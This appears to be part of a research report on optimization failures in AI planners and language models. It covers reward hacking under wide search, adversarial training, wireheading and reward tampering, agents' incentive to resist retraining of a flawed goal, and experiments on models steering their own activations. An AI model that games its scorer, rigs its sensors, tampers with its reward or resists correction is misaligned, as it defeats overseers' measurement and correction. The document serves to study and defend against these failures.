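In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as the generator and a reward model as the scorer. The language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, the reward model picked one, and the researchers checked it against the known answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder maths problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult questions mostly outside maths.

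The generator produced all of these answers, so they presumably looked like ordinary text. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, orderly solution that mixed up two people's laundry and got the wrong total. The faces bet could be right and the method could still choose badly, because looking like an answer is a much lower standard than being correct.

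Results for image generators fit this fairly well. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that drawing many images and keeping the highest-scoring one can help a lot if the scorer is suitable. But *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) warns that this kind of search can fit the scorer's biases without improving the images. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), in which the search kept the best of 195 images, calls the problem prevalent.

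According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as selection increases, real quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to what the generator produces. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that staying close to ordinary outputs limits the damage only if the scorer is accurate on those outputs. If the generator already makes a few overrated outputs, a wide search will find them, as it found the one-in-a-thousand glitches.

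Wahi also describes a system in which a small change to a language model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual job. It had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary and used those familiar words more often, without producing any strange output.

### Training the concept on the plans that fool it

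If ordinary plans can score too high on the concept, engineers might do better to fix the concept than to restrict the search. They can search for plans with inflated scores, label them correctly, and retrain the concept on them. This is adversarial training, which is also used to make image classifiers robust.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) tries this on reward models. An automated search looks for answers that one reward model scores above an ordinary answer but that have very high uncertainty, as measured using two reward models. The researchers add about 1,000 such answers to the training data, each paired with the ordinary answer, which is labeled as better, and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they attack the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

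That is quick progress, but it shows only that this search had stopped finding failures. A different search might still find some, as with the world models that Parthasarathy and colleagues retrained. Yu and colleagues think it is intractable to list every way to exploit a reward model, but fairly easy to collect examples of good answers.

The labels are a bigger problem. The researchers assumed that all thousand answers were bad, without checking each one, because answers so unfamiliar to the reward models are probably of low quality. That is a reasonable guess for strange text. But in a diamond planner, the same rule would label laboratory-grown diamonds as fakes the first time they appeared, and the concept would learn to reject them.

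The labels for a concept therefore have to come from somebody who knows what the designers want. For a world model, the real result of a plan is the correct label. But when the planner fills the safe with coated glass, that result doesn't show that glass was the wrong thing to collect. A jeweller has to test the stones, and the jeweller's verdict is useful only because the designers have already decided that chemical make-up matters more than sparkle.

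No such jeweller exists for "human flourishing". People can easily label a village where everybody is healthy and busy, but the search will produce outcomes nobody has seen, such as a society whose members have altered their own desires. Judging one might take years of study. People might also see only the parts of an outcome that the plan makes look good. If a village looks happy whenever inspectors visit, training on their honest labels will make the concept favor villages like that, and every further round will reinforce the mistake.

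### Scoring unfamiliar cases low

Engineers could avoid labelling unfamiliar outcomes by lowering the concept's score for all of them. Yu and colleagues built a version of this for their reward model. They trained a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. This network predicts less accurately on answers unlike those it trained on, so its error measures unfamiliarity. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picked the answer with the highest result.

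The table gives accuracy with 512 answers per question. The second network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

| How the system picks an answer | GSM8K | Harder maths | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus unfamiliarity | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest unfamiliarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests. On GSM8K it more than offset the damage from the wide search. On BBH-Hard, accuracy still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%. The system did better there when it ignored the reward model and took the most familiar answer, which means the reward model was doing harm even with the penalty.

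The penalty moved the laundry answer from first place to 996th of 1,000. But according to Yu and colleagues, the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required format, not because it confused two people. A wrong answer in the right format would have looked more familiar, so the penalty might have missed it. The workshop's coated glass could also get past such a penalty if it was unusual only in a way the concept didn't represent.

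Carey also points out that a planner maximizing a score minus a penalty usually settles on a single plan, and if that plan has a hidden fault, there is no limit on the expected harm. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random. In Yu's system the limit of n times the ordinary harm still applies, because the candidates are random samples from a language model. It wouldn't apply to a planner that searched freely for the plan with the best combined score.

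Like the preference for typical plans, the penalty also counts against good outcomes that are new.

### Asking when the concept is in doubt

A planner that is unsure whether an outcome counts could ask someone before acting. This works only if the planner scores plans by what people really want, which it knows only partly, and expects to learn more about that from the answer. A comment under Gillen and colleagues' *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) explains why holding several guesses isn't enough.

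In the comment's example, an AI considers putting everyone into a permanent coma of artificial pleasure. It thinks there is a 60% chance that people would want this. The coma is worth 100 if they do and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone has the opposite values. Imposing the coma without asking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average. The AI asks first, because asking doesn't reduce any of these values and doing what people say is then worth 100 whichever answer they give. (The comment gives the value of asking as 60, but its own figures give 100.)

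Now suppose the AI scores every outcome with the average of its present guesses. The coma is worth 20 and leaving people alone is worth −20, no matter what anybody later says. If there is a 60% chance that people say yes, asking and obeying is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. The AI therefore prefers to induce the coma at once, and it has a reason to block any update that might change its mind. It has the same doubts as the first version of the AI but, unlike that version, doesn't treat an answer as evidence about its goal.

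The first version stops asking once it is confident enough. If it is 99.9% sure that people want the coma, acting is worth 99.8. With a penalty of 1, perhaps for lost time, asking is worth only 99, so the AI acts. This saves a little time if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, it has done something terrible without any sense of having taken a risk.

A wide search makes this more likely. The planner asks about plans that look doubtful, but if its concept wrongly accepts a plan with full confidence, the plan scores high and the planner tends to choose it without asking. Arbital's AI that scanned a brain and ignored the people shouting "stop" had the same problem, since it believed it had nothing more to learn. Designers could require the planner to ask before carrying out any important plan, however confident it is. That would catch some of these errors, but it would interrupt people constantly,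 and they would still have to understand what the plan does.

### A mathematical definition in place of a learned concept

Jeremy Gillen and his co-authors, working in a training programme under Wentworth, designed their proposal to avoid relying on a learned concept such as "human flourishing". They describe it as similar to retargeting, except that programmers write the search themselves. The planner would still use a learned world model, which will contain some representation of the operator, the person whose goals the planner should serve. A mathematical formula would then infer those goals from the operator's behaviour.

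The formula asks how good the operator is at getting what a candidate goal describes. Let P(U) be the chance that a randomly chosen way of behaving would do at least as well by goal U as the operator does. A small P(U) suggests that the operator is aiming at U. Let K(U) be the number of bits in the shortest program that computes U, so that complicated goals have a large K. In the simplest version, a candidate goal gets a weight proportional to

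2^(−K(U)) / P(U).

Suppose the operator usually buys diamonds at a fair price but overpays before birthdays. If the goal is "get diamonds cheaply", perhaps one in 1,000 random ways of behaving does as well as the operator. A second goal adds an exception for birthdays and fits every purchase, so only one in 8,000 does as well, but this goal takes 20 more bits to describe. The better fit multiplies the second goal's weight by 8, and the extra length divides it by about a million. The formula therefore gives more weight to the first goal, which means the operator wants cheap diamonds and sometimes makes mistakes.

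This is how Gillen and colleagues hope to deal with human irrationality. The risk is that the birthday exception was not a mistake and the operator enjoys being generous. A commenter raised the general problem that you can't tell a person's goals from their errors by behaviour alone. Gillen and colleagues reply that their formula also includes the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. They admit that the formula probably doesn't strike the right balance between simplicity and competence, and suggest finding that balance through experiments on simpler agents whose goals are known.

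They tried the method only on a very small example, and they list many open problems. The worst is that nobody knows how to find the part of a neural network that represents a person's way of deciding, let alone replace it with a random one to compute P(U). The formula might also pick out a chess program, evolution or a thermometer, all of which have simpler goals than people do. If people aren't well described as pursuing any single goal, the formula could produce a simple goal whose best outcome the operator would hate. A planner that maximized that goal would have the original problem again, this time because of the formula's assumptions.

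The post ends with each author's later doubts. Gillen had come to think the main problem was learned parts of the system acquiring their own goals, and another author no longer expected advanced AI to have this design. Another commenter suggested modelling people the way they want to be modelled, which would mean consulting them about the formula's conclusions, but nobody in the discussion knew how to formalize that.

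### Where the missing information comes from

Two groups of designers could train identical diamond planners on identical examples, all of natural stones, even though only one group would accept laboratory-grown diamonds. The planners would have the same concept, activations and uncertainty, so neither could calculate which group it was built for, and someone would have to supply that information.

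*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, studies a situation of this kind, in which two possible goals differ only on a set of hard cases where the usual feedback is faulty. If each new answer about a hard case is right with probability ½ + ε, independently of the others, the probability that the majority of T answers is wrong is at most exp(−2Tε²). This bound falls below 1% with 15 answers if people are right 90% of the time, and with 231 if they are right 60% of the time. If the same fake fools most people, their answers are not independent, and more answers make the planner more confident in the wrong goal.

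The answers also have to cover the hard cases. If one case in a thousand is hard, a random sample would need 15,000 cases to include 15 hard ones. Searching for the concept's failures can find hard cases much faster, which is a good reason to combine adversarial training with human judgement.

Labelled failures and answers to the planner's questions both supply this missing information. Quantilizers and plan generators use a record of what people ordinarily do. This makes fake diamonds rare among the plans, but the planner still scores them as real ones. A penalty for unfamiliarity adds no information about which unfamiliar outcomes are good. Gillen's formula uses evidence about a person, but the designers have to decide in advance how to interpret that evidence.

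A second learned scorer can sometimes help. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) reports better images when one scorer guides small adjustments and a different one decides which images to keep. But two scorers can share a weakness, as the Go programs did, so somebody still has to check the results without relying on either scorer.

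## When the planner steers its own activations

The repairs so far change how hard the planner searches or how its concept scores outcomes. A planner that can raise its "diamond" activation directly could bypass all of them, because it would no longer need to find an outcome that scores well. Whether it would try depends on what it is searching for.

### Two ways to use the same concept

Engineers could connect a planner to its "diamond" concept in either of these ways:

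```
DESIGN 1: score the outcome
for each plan:
    outcome = world_model(plan)
    score = diamond(outcome)
carry out the plan with the highest score

DESIGN 2: make the concept fire
for each option:
    score = activation "diamond" reaches if the system takes the option
take the option with the highest score
```

If the only options are to buy stones or dig for them, the two designs will mostly do the same things, because getting diamonds is also how to activate the concept. They behave differently once the options include changing the system's sensors, memory or train of thought.

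Design 1 ranks plans by c(M(a)), the unaltered concept's response to the prediction. Design 2 ranks them by y(a), the activation the concept actually reaches. The self-steering term is y(a) − c(M(a)), so each point of self-steering adds a point to a plan's score under Design 2 and nothing under Design 1. Self-steering is therefore a goal only in Design 2, though it could still happen by accident in Design 1 if thinking about a plan disturbed the concept.

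Design 2 can raise the activation in two ways. It can carry out a plan that changes its future mind or senses, such as taping a photograph of diamonds over its camera. It can also activate the concept while it is still deciding what to do, for example by vividly imagining a full safe. Researchers have developed good defences against the first, but these don't automatically cover the second.

### The delusion box

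Ring and Orseau described the first route in 2011 with a thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that only maximizes observed reward will set the box to show the maximum reward, whatever is happening outside. Researchers often call this wireheading.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) model this idea mathematically in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's actions lead to a state s. A person looks at s and gives it an inner reward, u\*(s), where u\* represents what that person really wants. The agent sees only r = d(u\*(s)), where the self-delusion function d describes what the agent has done to its sensors. If the sensors are intact, d changes nothing. If a chess program has rigged its sensor to report a win every time, d returns 1 whatever is on the board.

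A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns to maximize reward, values an action a by the reward it expects to see:

Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

Here B stands for the agent's own probabilities. A *utility agent* instead applies a fixed function u to the state it expects:

Σ B(s | a) u(s)

The observed reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so the utility agent gains nothing from a rigged sensor. Design 1 closely resembles this agent, with the concept in place of u, and Design 2 resembles the reinforcement-learning agent. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people deciding whether to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies pleasant delusions for life. The reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, but the utility agent wouldn't.

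Somebody has to write down u for a utility agent, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. One compromise is an agent that learns u from its rewards, but this can bring the problem back. Suppose the diamond planner knows that its designers want natural stones, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they would be just as pleased with laboratory-grown ones. It can deliver laboratory-grown stones for certain, for an expected value of 0.5, or try for a natural stone with an 80% chance of success, for an expected value of 0.8. It could also deliver laboratory-grown stones and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would then take the report as proof that the designers like those stones. The planner foresees this, values the rigged plan at 1, and chooses it. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as the reinforcement-learning agent does.

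Their remedy uses two predictions of the reward. One, B, is for what the sensor will report. The other, C, is for what the person would give, averaged over the goals the person might have. For an honest delivery of laboratory-grown stones, both give a 50% chance of a reward. For the rigged delivery, B gives 100% and C still gives 50%. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every state that the action could lead to, so it has to drop the rigged plan and try for a natural stone. Under this rule, the value of an action reduces to

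Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

which scores the outcome by what the agent now believes the person wants.

The agent can still learn from rewards it actually receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the fridge.

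The rule is attractive because designers don't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor, but they do have to make B and C agree whenever the sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that robustly. They also assume that the sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. The rule doesn't protect against misclassification. If every goal the agent considers possible counts coated glass as diamond, B and C will agree about the glass, and the agent can make it.

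### Scoring the future with the present concept

A system might also alter the rule that scores it. Some Super Mario environments have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and that code could in principle change how the game awards points. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this reward tampering and distinguish it from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the rule without changing it. Reward tampering is the first route to self-steering, while reward gaming roughly corresponds to what this report calls misclassification.

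Their solution is *current-reward-function optimization*. The agent predicts what would happen under each policy, then scores every predicted future with its current reward function, even if the policy would change that function. For a planner with a learned concept, this becomes *present-concept evaluation*.

The demonstration uses a small grid world with diamonds and a larger number of rocks. Word blocks in the world spell out what earns reward, and the agent can push them around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The user wants diamonds. A standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly learns to push the reward word so that rocks count, then collects rocks. The agent that uses the current rule goes for the diamonds. The standard agent earns more reward but does much worse at the user's task.

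An action can increase later rewards by changing the world or by changing the rule that assigns them. The agent would score higher if its current rule were different, but no action it takes now can change the rule it is already using to choose that action. The agent therefore gains nothing by tampering with the rule, and the designers don't have to rely on locks or encryption that a more capable agent might get around.

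The same reasoning works for the diamond planner:

| Plan | Predicted result | Present concept's response | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the dealer | Two diamonds in the safe | 6 | 6 |
| Retrain "diamond" on gravel, then collect gravel | A safe full of gravel | 0 | 10 |
| Tape a photograph over the camera | An empty safe and a covered camera | 0 | 9 |

Present-concept evaluation uses the third column, so the planner goes to the dealer. The other two plans lose because they bring in no diamonds, so the planner doesn't have to recognize them as cheating.

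The planner will prefer real diamonds to the photograph only if its world model predicts what will be in the safe. Many of the recent world models described earlier predict future camera images, or compressed versions of them. In those predictions, a photograph of diamonds may be identical to a real pile, and the present concept will respond strongly to both. Under the equation, this is misclassification, for the same reason as when the model had no variable for what stones are made of. Everitt and colleagues likewise treat tampering with observations, beliefs and users' feedback as further problems that need their own solutions.

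### The moon on the ceiling

Byrnes explains the same idea by supposing that you love the moon and a supervillain is threatening to blow it up. You could train yourself to believe that "the moon" is a circle of white paper taped to your ceiling, which is in no danger. You wouldn't, because you would judge that plan by what you care about now, which is the real moon. For the same reason, Byrnes expects that an AI that values human flourishing would not convince itself that "human flourishing" means hydrogen.

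A commenter objected that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject an oil called synthol, which makes their arms look bigger without adding muscle. People who value peace and harmony may avoid every argument until their conflicts become impossible to solve. Somebody who thinks the moon is the paper circle will protect the paper. If you try to correct them, they will judge your correction by the same mistaken idea, and it will seem like a worse option because a rock in space is much harder to protect.

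Byrnes answered that some of these people simply want something else, like a bodybuilder who wants enormous arms and gets them. That seems right, and such people aren't fooling themselves in the way the moon example rules out. But the point about correction still holds, because evaluating plans by the present concept protects a bad concept as well as a good one. A defence against self-steering can therefore make misclassification harder to repair. Suppose engineers plan to retrain the diamond planner to reject coated glass. The planner predicts that it would then stop making the glass, which it now counts as diamond, so the retraining looks like a loss by its present concept. Byrnes expects an agent with goals for the distant future to resist changes to them.

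The agent in the rocks-and-diamonds experiment may avoid this. It learned one set of values for collecting rocks and another for collecting diamonds, and it always used the set that matched the current rule. It had no reason to protect the old rule, but if it accidentally knocked the reward word out of place, it could start collecting rocks.

### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that still maximizes reward but is cautious about anything new. The agent holds many possible world models, each with a probability based on its experience. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. Then it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

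Suppose it has four models and two options, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| World model | Probability | Reward from buying diamonds | Reward from rigging the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

An agent that maximizes the average reward rigs the sensor, which is worth about 0.88, compared with 0.58 for buying. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers models A, B and C. Across these models, the worst result is 0.5 for buying and 0.1 for rigging, so it buys. With β = 0.5, it considers only model A and rigs the sensor.

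Model C stays plausible because the agent has never rigged its sensor. A model in which rigging the sensor ends in disaster therefore fits the agent's observations as well as one in which it doesn't. Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that, for any event in a class fixed in advance, some β makes it as likely as the designers wish that the agent never causes the event for the first time. They don't need to be able to describe the event.

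A pessimistic agent with nobody to learn from would hardly try anything, so this agent also has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

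The guarantee requires one of the agent's models to be true, and nobody can compute the ideal version. The guarantee also doesn't cover the mentor's actions, so if the mentor rigs a sensor even once, it no longer rules out the agent doing the same. Within those limits, pessimism can block bad results from any of the three errors if nothing like those results has happened before, but it doesn't correct the errors. The theory deals with the agent's actions, observations and rewards, but it treats the agent's thinking as a calculation outside the world, so it can't describe a thought that activates a concept.

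### Thoughts that excite the concept

Byrnes once sketched a plan, which he called lousy but not hopeless, for aiming an AI at human flourishing. The AI watches many videos, and people mark the moments when a video shows human flourishing or someone says those words. One part of the AI learns from these marks to respond when the AI's thoughts are about human flourishing. The engineers then reward the AI in proportion to how strongly each thought activates that part.

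Suppose the AI has two thoughts. One is a plan to repair a village's water pump, which activates the concept at only 4 because it is mostly about pipes and seals. The other is a vivid scene of the villagers dancing, which includes no plan but activates the concept at 9. If the AI is rewarded for how strongly its thoughts activate the concept, it will learn to imagine the dancing.

Present-concept evaluation doesn't prevent this, because the present concept is what responds at 9. If a is the option of continuing to imagine the village, y(a) is 9. But c(M(a)) is about 0, because the predicted outcome is that the AI imagines something pleasant while the village's pump stays broken. Under the equation, the excess is still self-steering, even though the AI hasn't altered its concept, covered its camera or planned to do either.

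For the defence to work, the AI must therefore use its present concept and also apply it to the predicted result of a plan, not to whatever it happens to be thinking about. In Design 1 the programmers ensure the concept is applied correctly by giving it only the world model's predictions. This is much harder in the brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind, if imagining a village and predicting one use the same machinery. He says that such an AI has to learn that the real world is real and that videos aren't, and it would presumably also have to learn that what it imagines isn't real.

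Byrnes's moon argument doesn't cover daydreams, because it assumes that changing your own beliefs is complicated enough to need a plan, and that you would judge the plan before carrying it out. If the AI compares "imagine the village" with "repair the pump" as plans, it will see that only repairing the pump leads to a better village. But the AI can daydream without a plan, and by the time it could judge the thought, the thought has already activated the concept and been rewarded.

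A search over thoughts also has more freedom than a search over plans, because a thought doesn't have to represent an outcome that actions could bring about. If the concept is a direction w in the network's activations g, the search could find any g that makes w·g large, even one that doesn't represent a possible world, much as searches over images found noise that a classifier labeled a bell pepper. Experiments on language models can test how far real networks can change their own activations.

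Design 1 is also somewhat exposed to this, because a planner has to think about a plan to score it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, gives the example of a plan to imagine, in detail, a superintelligence that is trying to persuade you to build it. Just thinking through the plan could corrupt your judgement of it.

### Would a planner look for its own evaluator's mistakes?

Turner (2022) argues in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* that a sensible planner would avoid such thoughts. He thinks designers create the danger when they build an AI to please a grader, meaning anything that rates its plans. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. In the second case, the child benefits from every plan that fools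 her, so she can rely on him only if she would correctly rate every plan he might think of. In an earlier essay, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an AI as capable as the one it grades.

The first child doesn't need a perfect idea of hard work. For Turner, a value is a large collection of learned habits that influence decisions, such as reaching for candy when you see some. A person who lost a few of their candy habits would still like candy. Turner also thinks it's a mistake to ask which plan would activate those habits most strongly, because the habits help choose plans and aren't what the person is trying to maximize.

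A planner that can reflect on its own thinking can choose what to think about. It might predict that imagining the persuasive superintelligence would leave it tricked and without diamonds, while working on a better way to make diamonds would get it more of them, so it works on the better way. In a comment Turner quotes, Vivek Hebbar describes a planner that asks its evaluator to rate the plan "search as widely as possible for whatever you rate highest". A good evaluator gives this plan a low rating because it expects the search to find something that fools it. In effect, the planner applies present-concept evaluation to its own method of searching.

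This argument applies to self-steering and misprediction, because in both cases the planner can foresee, by its own standards, that it will end up without diamonds. It doesn't apply to misclassification, because a planner whose concept accepts coated glass may correctly foresee that a wide search will lead it to the glass workshop, and count that as a success. Hebbar's planner could do better because it treats its evaluator as an approximation to some ideal. But another commenter pointed out that he doesn't know what his own ideal is, so it isn't clear what he would be approximating.

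People are the best evidence that reflective planners exist, but their record is mixed. The same commenter noted that people often talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies without any exhaustive search. Turner replied that other people have usually shaped those ideas to win converts, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. A different critic thought that a capable enough AI would work out what all its habits were for, combine them into one explicit goal and maximize it. The critic thought this would bring back the old problem.

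### Rohin Shah's reply

Turner's essay includes rough code for a planner that values diamonds. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes, and accepts a change if the predicted result contains more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. (The printed code predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, evidently by mistake.) Shah said this looked like an ordinary planner, and that he would have expected Turner to call it an agent that optimizes a grader.

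To find the difference, Shah wrote out two versions of the scoring step. One uses the world model to predict how many diamonds there will be, and the other uses it to predict the diamond grader's output. Either way, the system chooses plans by the output of a predictive model. He also wasn't sure that the second version would be terrible. If the grader examined the plan as well, and gave low scores to plans that would trick or replace it, the system might still produce diamonds.

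Turner answered that the two systems would also think of different plans. Training that rewards high grades teaches a system tricks for getting them, such as studying how the grader works, while training that rewards diamonds teaches it about diamonds. He admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimizer. Shah accepted the point about training, but said that Turner then needed to argue about how training would go, whereas most of his argument had been about the finished design.

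Shah's main objection is that Turner leaves out the designers. Suppose they try to give an AI the goal of making diamonds, but the goal comes out slightly wrong. The designers are working to make the AI's goal match theirs, while the AI looks for outcomes that score highly on its own goal, including some they would hate. From the outside, an AI with a directly held goal is at odds with its designers in much the same way as an AI that exploits its grader.

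Turner responds to a similar objection in a footnote. If a parent likes lattes and a child likes mochas, the child just wants a mocha and isn't searching for drinks that the parent would underrate. This fairly describes the child's motives, but selection doesn't depend on motives. In the thousand-plan example, the search picked overrated plans although no part of it was looking for errors. So Shah seems to be right about misclassification, which affects both kinds of AI, while Turner's distinction between wanting diamonds and wanting a high reading matters greatly for self-steering.

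Misprediction could fall on either side, as another participant showed by splitting the grader in two. One part predicts a plan's outcome, and the other scores that outcome. An AI that wants its real outcomes to score well has a reason to improve the predictor. An AI that wants its plans to get high scores benefits when the predictor is too optimistic, and would be happy to study the predictor in order to exploit it. In the notation used here:

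| What the planner wants to be high | Misprediction | Misclassification | Self-steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| c(T(a)), the score of the real outcome | Tries to avoid it | Sees nothing wrong | Tries to avoid it |
| c(M(a)), the score of the predicted outcome | Looks for it | Sees nothing wrong | Gains nothing from it |
| y(a), the activation itself | Doesn't mind it | Sees nothing wrong | Looks for it |

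Design 1 could belong in either of the first two rows, because a planner that wants c(T(a)) has only c(M(a)) to go by when it chooses. Offering it a geological survey would show which row it belongs in. A planner in the first row would buy the survey if better information was worth the price, while one in the second would rather keep its favorable prediction about the hill.

The participant concluded from this that designers who use a grader have to make the AI care about the grades and also make the grades impossible to exploit, whereas designers who instil a goal directly only have to make the AI care about diamonds. Shah replied that both tasks reduce to judging the AI's plans accurately. He argued that designers who can't do this will reward plans made for the wrong reasons and so instil the wrong goal, while designers who can do it already have a good grader. He asked for a scenario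 in which one kind of AI fails and the other has no similar failure.

Their views ended up fairly close. The participant still preferred directly held goals but agreed that the case wasn't obvious. Shah leaned towards graders for designers who don't yet know what they want. A grader that leaves open whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest mark to a plan that helps people decide, whereas designers who train a goal directly have to choose a stone first.

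### The counterfeit money

In another exchange about Turner's ideas, a commenter came close to separating two of the three errors. The commenter imagined an AI that wants a million dollars and described two ways it might fool itself. The first, which is self-steering, is to tamper with its own mind or senses so that it seems to have the money. The AI would reject this plan because it judges the predicted future before anything has fooled it, and that future contains no money. The second, which is misclassification, is to print a million dollars in counterfeit notes. If training had left the AI rating fake money as highly as real money, it would be entirely satisfied with the notes, and only the people who trained it would be disappointed.

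The commenter's opponent, who made the bet about faces described earlier, agreed about the first plan but doubted that the AI would choose the second. The opponent argued that an AI planning a counterfeiting operation needs a world model that represents counterfeit money, so it would be odd if the part that judges outcomes, which gets its information from that model, couldn't distinguish it from real money. The part that suggests plans had also learned from plans that earned real money, which involve different steps.

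The commenter replied that Nikola Tesla had no idea of a three-phase motor until he invented one, so an AI could think of counterfeiting without having met it in training. A capable AI also compares many plans before choosing one. The commenter proposed an AI that picks a future h with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), where U is the AI's own score and T is a small number. With T = 0.1, a counterfeit future that scores 10 is about 22,000 times as likely as an honest one that scores 9. The opponent objected that no real AI could score every possible future to calculate these probabilities. A real AI would have to rely on a generator's suggestions, as in the bet about faces. The results of Yu and colleagues give the commenter some support, since their reward model made worse choices when it had more ordinary-looking answers to choose from.

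The opponent also argued that an AI trying to make a million dollars gets further by thinking about what work is available nearby than by studying its own value function to see what would score well, so learning should strengthen the first habit and weaken the second. That is a good reason to expect little self-steering in an AI whose training rewards thoughts for their progress towards real money. But Byrnes's scheme rewards thoughts for activating a concept, so the same learning process would strengthen the habit of looking for whatever activates that concept.

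## Evidence that networks can change their own activations

Training can strengthen that habit only if the AI sometimes succeeds in raising its own activations. Self-steering therefore needs an *ability* to change an activation without bringing about a better outcome, and a *motive*, which here means anything in a system's instructions or training that favours a high activation. Most of the evidence comes from language models. They aren't built with a separate planner and world model, but researchers can easily record their activations.

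### Neurofeedback for a language model

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their own brain activity, perhaps as a circle on a screen, and learn by trial and error to make the circle grow. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion.

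Each model processed short sentences describing acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The researchers recorded its activations and measured how far they lay along one chosen direction, as with w·g. Sentences above the median got the label 1 and the rest got 0. In a prompt, the researchers then showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences and told it that the labels reflected its internal activity, but not which direction they measured.

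Next, the prompt asked the model to imitate label 1 or label 0. In one version of the task, the model wrote a sentence of its own. In the other, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen sentence as the model's reply, so the model could not raise the activation by choosing its words. (They also asked models to predict the label of a new sentence, a test of monitoring that *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) extends to models' beliefs.)

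The researchers tried eight directions in each of five layers. One came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral behaviour. The other seven were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Their ranks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, and most of them have no clear meaning to people.

The researchers measured control with Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations under the two instructions divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0.5 and both sets of activations are normally distributed, the average of the higher set is above about 69% of the lower set. When models wrote their own sentences, d was largest for the moral direction, smaller for the early components and smallest for the late ones. It was generally larger in bigger models and deeper layers. The largest Llama model could sometimes push its "moral" activation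 beyond the range that ordinary sentences produced.

The late components were also harder to control by a second measure. For each direction, Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on that direction by the average effect on all the components. The ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 but below 1 for 128 and 512, so asking a model to move component 512 tended to move other directions more. They estimate that the controllable part of the activations has between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of thousands. This rough estimate, based on seven components, suggests that a model can't set its activations arbitrarily.

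With inserted sentences, the pattern was similar but the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers.

### Could an outsider have done the same?

Suppose the sentences labelled 1 are about helping strangers and those labelled 0 are about stealing. Anyone can continue that pattern by writing about kindness, without knowing anything about activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the models may have done this. They think the inserted sentences don't rule it out either, because a model preparing to write something kind may carry traces of that plan in its activations while it processes the researchers' words.

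In their own experiment, the model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and try to maximize a score between 0 and 100. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, but the model wasn't told that. In some sessions a higher probe reading raised the score, in others it lowered the score, and in the rest the score was random. For sentiment, readings from the middle layer rose in all three kinds of session, including the random ones, so a rise alone doesn't show that the model was responding to the score. The test is whether the reading ended higher when the score rewarded high readings than when it rewarded low ones.

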